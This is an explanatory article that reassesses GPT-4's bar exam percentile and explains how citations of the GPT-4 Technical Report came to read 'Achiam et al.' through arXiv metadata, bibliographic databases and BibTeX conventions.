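Contamination probably does not explain the bar exam score. The law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito, working with the legal AI company Casetext, gave GPT-4 the July 2022 exam, which is later than nearly all of its training data. They reported a score of 297, according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. OpenAI reported 298.

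The percentile is much less well supported than the score. OpenAI cited no source for it, and the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez 2024) found that a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they score lower than those who take it in July. The median in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

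Martínez compared GPT-4 with three other groups:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone taking the July exam | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first row comes from an Illinois chart for July. For the other two, Martínez had to estimate the spread of scores. First-time takers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and examiners scale the essays to match, so the average total should be 287.6. Martínez assumed a normal distribution, worked out its width from New York's pass mark and pass rate, and calculated the share of people below 298. For the last row, Martínez counted only people who scored at least 270, the most common pass mark.

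The paper's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile among those who passed, but its table gives the 45th. The table's figure fits the method better. If GPT-4 scores above 62% of first-time takers and, as the same distribution implies, about 30% of them fail, then it scores above roughly 32 of every 70 who pass, or 46%.

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) that the 90th percentile was conservative, because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with people who took the exam before the pandemic, which may have harmed law students' learning. Neither argument addresses the main criticism, that February test takers are the wrong comparison for a claim about test takers in general because they are largely people who had failed before. "Top 10%" is defensible only as a comparison with that group. OpenAI didn't immediately respond to Reuters.

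*Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* closely reproduced the multiple-choice score. Martínez repeated that half of the exam 50 times with various settings and instructions, and GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, compared with 75.7% in the original study. The prompt affected accuracy, which was 70.9% with a bare request to answer the question and 79.5% with worked examples and the best settings.

The essay score is less certain. The original graders were lawyers, but they didn't report having bar exam training or using a formal rubric. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample good answers from Maryland that had no published scores, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. Independent lawyers later graded some of the essays blind and gave scores at least as high. Martínez estimated that if the true essay score were only 9 points lower, GPT-4's essays would fall from the 42nd percentile to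 the 24th among first-time takers.

They would matter much less for whether GPT-4 passed. Its essays could lose 28 of their 140 points and it would still reach 270.

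## How "OpenAI (2023)" became "Achiam et al.", December 2023 to 2026

Papers that quote GPT-4's scores credit them to OpenAI or to Achiam, depending largely on where their writers got the reference. OpenAI's request to be cited as "OpenAI (2023)" is still on the title page of the latest version, but the author list on arXiv has grown from one name to about 280.

### The changes on arXiv

When uploading a paper to arXiv, the submitter types the author names into a form. These names don't have to match the title page. arXiv stores them as metadata with each version of the paper, and other databases copy them.

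| Version | Date | Authors in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 March 2023 | OpenAI |
| 4 | 19 December 2023 | Probably OpenAI, then the individuals |
| 5 | 1 March 2024 | OpenAI, then the individuals from Josh Achiam on |
| 6 | 4 March 2024 | The same |

The comments on version 5 include "updated authors list". OpenAI made the change between versions 3 and 5, most likely with version 4, the first revision in almost nine months.

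The GPT-4 Technical Report still has only the company's name on its title page. It gives a shared company address for correspondence, whereas papers usually name a researcher.

OpenAI had put its own name before those of individuals in earlier papers. Its page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, has three such papers from 2018 to 2021, all on robotics or related simulations. One of them, on solving a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand, lists 18 people almost alphabetically, starting with Ilge Akkaya, while the GPT-4 report lists 280. Other papers often cite the Rubik's Cube paper as "Akkaya et al.", so a researcher's name had already replaced OpenAI's in citations before Achiam's did.

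### From the metadata to a citation

A reference to the report usually takes shape in four steps:

1. OpenAI enters the authors' names on arXiv.
2. A database such as Google Scholar copies the names, sometimes with changes.
3. Someone writing a paper clicks "cite" and copies an entry in BibTeX, a common text format for references.
4. The journal's or conference's citation style turns that entry into a short citation in the text and a longer one in the reference list.

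OpenAI's name can drop out at the second step, because Google Scholar's entry omits it, keeps the first ten people and replaces the rest with "others". At the fourth step, the citation style shortens the ten names to the first surname and "et al." Neither step involves any judgement about who led the work.

Here are two entries for the same report. The first has OpenAI as the corporate author, and the second is a shorter version of the Google Scholar entry:

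```
@misc{openai2023gpt4,
  author = {{OpenAI}},
  title  = {{GPT-4} Technical Report},
  year   = {2023}
}

@misc{achiam2023gpt4,
  author = {Achiam, Josh and Adler, Steven and
            Agarwal, Sandhini and others},
  title  = {{GPT-4} Technical Report},
  year   = {2023}
}
```

In a typical author-year style, they produce:

| Entry | In the text | In the reference list |
|---|---|---|
| First | OpenAI (2023) | OpenAI. 2023. GPT-4 Technical Report. |
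| Second | Achiam et al. (2023) | Josh Achiam, Steven Adler, Sandhini Agarwal, et al. 2023. GPT-4 Technical Report. |

The extra braces around "OpenAI" make BibTeX treat the name as a single unit. Without them, BibTeX takes the last word of a name as the surname, so it would read "Google DeepMind" as a person with the first name Google and the surname DeepMind. "OpenAI" is one word, so it works without the braces, but using them is a good habit.

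Semantic Scholar, another search engine for papers, has also supplied an entry that produces "Achiam et al." It lists the first author as "OpenAI Josh Achiam", with no separator between the company and the person. BibTeX applies the same rule about surnames and treats "Achiam" as the surname and "OpenAI Josh" as the first names, so the short citation omits OpenAI.

arXiv's own export keeps OpenAI as a separate first author and takes the year from the latest version. The result is a third form, "OpenAI et al. (2024)", which differs from the one OpenAI asked for in both the name and the date.

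### Both forms in papers of 2025 and 2026

Recent reference lists show signs of both arXiv's export and Google Scholar's entry. *ToolComp* (2025), on a test of how well models use tools, and *EffGen* (2026), on small models as agents, both list OpenAI first, then Achiam and a great many others, with the date 2024, as in arXiv's export. *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), a study of people working with several robots, also uses the date 2024 and prints the names through to Barret Zoph.

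The *EffGen* bibliography has further evidence of automatic copying. Its next entry, apparently for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, begins with "OpenAI", a colon, and Sandhini Agarwal, with commas on both sides of the colon as though it were an author. On arXiv, a colon often separates a group's name from its members, and the software evidently processed it as another name.

Three other papers from 2026 leave OpenAI out of the citation and begin the list of authors with Achiam. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), which describes another language model, and *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026), on a training method, both list ten people, from Achiam to Shyamal Anadkat, followed by "et al." *Tracking the Moving Frontier* (2026), on reinforcement learning, lists the same ten followed by "and 1 others", although there are about 270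 others. The citation style probably counted the word "others" in the Google Scholar entry as an eleventh author.

The writers can't have taken this list from the report, because its title page has no individual names and its contributor list starts with Christopher Berner. They, or someone whose bibliography they reused, must have copied it from a database. These six papers show that both forms are in current use, but they are too few to show which is more common.

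Some writers now ask a language model for the BibTeX entry, which adds another source of variation. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tests commercial models on this task and classifies their errors. The researchers built a tool, clibib, to counter these errors and used it for every entry in their own paper, but they still checked the entries by hand.

### What the databases record

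Databases disagree about who wrote the report, and some of their records are out of date or wrong.

On 25 April 2024, more than seven weeks after OpenAI had added the individual authors on arXiv, dblp still listed OpenAI as the only author, marked as a group so that it wouldn't be mistaken for a person. The NASA Astrophysics Data System, which covers arXiv papers as well as astronomy, gives each paper a code that ends with the first author's initial. The code for the GPT-4 report ends in O, for OpenAI.

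The repository of Incheon National University in Korea lists only OpenAI as the author and gives the length of the author list as the reason. It also puts the number of contributors at 71, about a quarter of the number on arXiv.

In *Analyzing the homerun year for LLMs*, Parisot and Zavrel (2024) ranked the most cited AI papers of 2023 for the search company Zeta Alpha. The GPT-4 report was fourth, with 3,384 Google Scholar citations on 20 September 2024. The top three papers were all from Meta, led by the one on its first LLaMA model with 8,534.

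The record in OpenAlex, an open database of research, is harder to establish. An undated page on a third-party site looks like a copy of it, judging by the automatic topic labels. One of these is "Security token", probably a confusion with the tokens that GPT-4 predicts. The page gives 2,266 citations and lists two authors, OpenAI and a person who isn't on the arXiv list.

| Record | Date | Authors | Citations |
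|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, version 6 | 4 March 2024 | OpenAI, then about 280 people | Not counted |
| dblp | 25 April 2024 | OpenAI | Not counted |
| Google Scholar | 20 September 2024 (count) | Achiam first, without OpenAI | 3,384 |
| Semantic Scholar | Undated | "OpenAI Josh Achiam" first | No dated count |
| Possible OpenAlex copy | Undated | OpenAI and an unlisted person | 2,266 |

### Effects on counts and credit

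If a database doesn't match "OpenAI (2023)" with "Achiam et al. (2023)", it may create two records for the report and split the citation count. The arXiv number makes the match easy, but some references leave it out. Parisot and Zavrel took their figure of 3,384 from Google Scholar and don't mention merging duplicates, so it could be too low.

The gap between 3,384 and 2,266 is poor evidence of splitting because Google Scholar and OpenAlex cover different sets of publications, and the 2,266 figure has no date. Measuring the splitting would require collecting every record for the report in a single database on the same day.

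A database that links Achiam to the report could also add thousands of citations to his personal total, although OpenAI credits him with three tasks on it. As of 15 February 2025, dblp's *Joshua Achiam* page included the 2024 paper on rule-based rewards and the 2021 Codex paper, but not the GPT-4 report. This is arguably the most useful treatment for evaluating Achiam's work, because his part in those two papers is much easier to assess.

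Other databases may be less accurate. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the OpenAlex database, describes duplicate author profiles as common. Researchers can use a form to merge profiles, add missing papers or remove papers by other people. But the form is designed for plain mistakes, and Achiam did contribute to the GPT-4 report.

Databases can also credit OpenAI incorrectly as an institution. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), a study of companies' research, used OpenAlex to match papers to companies. For one publication, OpenAlex had swapped two authors' employers, listing Geoffrey Hinton at OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever at Google. In another case, its authorship data at first omitted OpenAI, and the researchers' amendments only partly corrected this. Removing the company from a list of authors makes such errors more likely, because the database then has to infer the employer from each person's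 details.

The most obvious risk is that readers assume Achiam led GPT-4, though it's difficult to say how many do. The assumption would be reasonable because alphabetical order is rare in most fields. The bibliometrics researcher Ludo Waltman estimated in *An empirical analysis of the use of alphabetical authorship in scientific publishing* (2012) that authors had deliberately chosen it for fewer than 4% of papers published in 2011. It was most common in mathematics, economics and particle physics.

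### Should the company or the people be the author?

The first argument for naming OpenAI is that the company is responsible for the report. It decided what to test, what to publish and what to leave out. If the bar exam percentile is misleading, OpenAI should answer for it, but a citation to "Achiam et al." names someone with no recorded part in the exams.

The company's name is also more stable than the first author's. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* cites Meta's main paper on its Llama 3 models as "Dubey et al.", while *Transformation-Augmented GRPO* cites it as "Grattafiori et al." The citation changed because Meta had sorted the names at the top of the author list by first name, and a revision put Aaron Grattafiori above Abhimanyu Dubey. Papers from 2026 still use both versions.

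The case for naming individuals is that people did the work and need credit for it, particularly when they apply for jobs elsewhere. Several of the leads on GPT-4 have since left OpenAI, and a reference that names only the company doesn't help them much. Named people are also easier to question about a result than a company is.

This is a good argument for publishing the names, but a weak one for "Achiam et al.", which credits one person and leaves out about 279. Alphabetical order avoids arguments about who did more, but it seems to reward people for having surnames early in the alphabet. In *What's in a Surname?* (2006), the economists Liran Einav and Leeat Yariv found that economists with such surnames were more likely to have tenure at top departments. They found no such pattern in psychology, where authors don't usually list themselves alphabetically.

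Particle physics has had this problem for longer. The ATLAS experiment at CERN lists thousands of authors alphabetically, and many papers cite its results as "Aad et al.", after the physicist Georges Aad. Others cite "ATLAS Collaboration", which makes the source of the result much clearer. The same solution works well for OpenAI, because the citation can name the company and readers can look up who did what in the GPT-4 report's contributor list.

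### Later model reports

OpenAI has continued to list individuals on arXiv, but not always in the same order:

| Report | First individual | Order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Technical Report | Josh Achiam | Surname |
| GPT-4o System Card | Aaron Hurst | First name |
| OpenAI o1 System Card | Aaron Jaech | First name |
| GPT-5 System Card | Aaditya Singh | First name |
| gpt-oss model card | Sandhini Agarwal | Surname |

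As a result, papers cite GPT-4o as "Hurst et al." and o1 as "Jaech et al.", and a reader could easily think a different scientist led each model. If OpenAI had sorted the GPT-4 list by first name, the usual citation would probably be "Mehta et al.", after Aalok Mehta.

Papers also cite other companies' reports under a person's name instead of the company's. The Chinese company DeepSeek listed itself first on the arXiv record for its report on the R1 model, but *Transformation-Augmented GRPO* cites the report under Daya Guo.

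Google ordered the names on its Gemini 2.5 paper so that the initials of the first names spell a message. The list starts with Gheorghe, Eric, Mike, Ice, Noveen, Inderjit, Marcel, Ori, Dan and Evan, which gives "GEMINI MODE", and the message continues from there. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* therefore cites the paper under Gheorghe Comanici, whose first place is even weaker evidence of leadership than it would be in an alphabetical list.

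### How to cite the report

The best citation is the one OpenAI asks for, "OpenAI (2023)", with a full reference such as:

> OpenAI. 2023. *GPT-4 Technical Report*. arXiv preprint, version 6, revised 4 March 2024.

A complete reference should also have the arXiv number, which lets databases match it with other forms of the citation. The year is still 2023, when the report came out, although arXiv's export gives 2024. In BibTeX, replacing the whole author field with the company's name in double braces fixes the author name. A paper that cites several OpenAI documents from 2023 can distinguish them as 2023a, 2023b and so on.

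Version 6 is the sensible default because it is the latest. But a writer who read an earlier version should cite that one, since OpenAI changed more than the author list. For example, the system card's passage about requests in Morse code appears only in later revisions. The right source for a claim about what OpenAI disclosed at launch is a version from March 2023.

If a journal insists on individual names, keeping OpenAI as the first author produces "OpenAI et al. (2023)", which at least identifies the company. Anyone looking for papers that cite the report can search for both "OpenAI" and "Achiam", or for the arXiv number.
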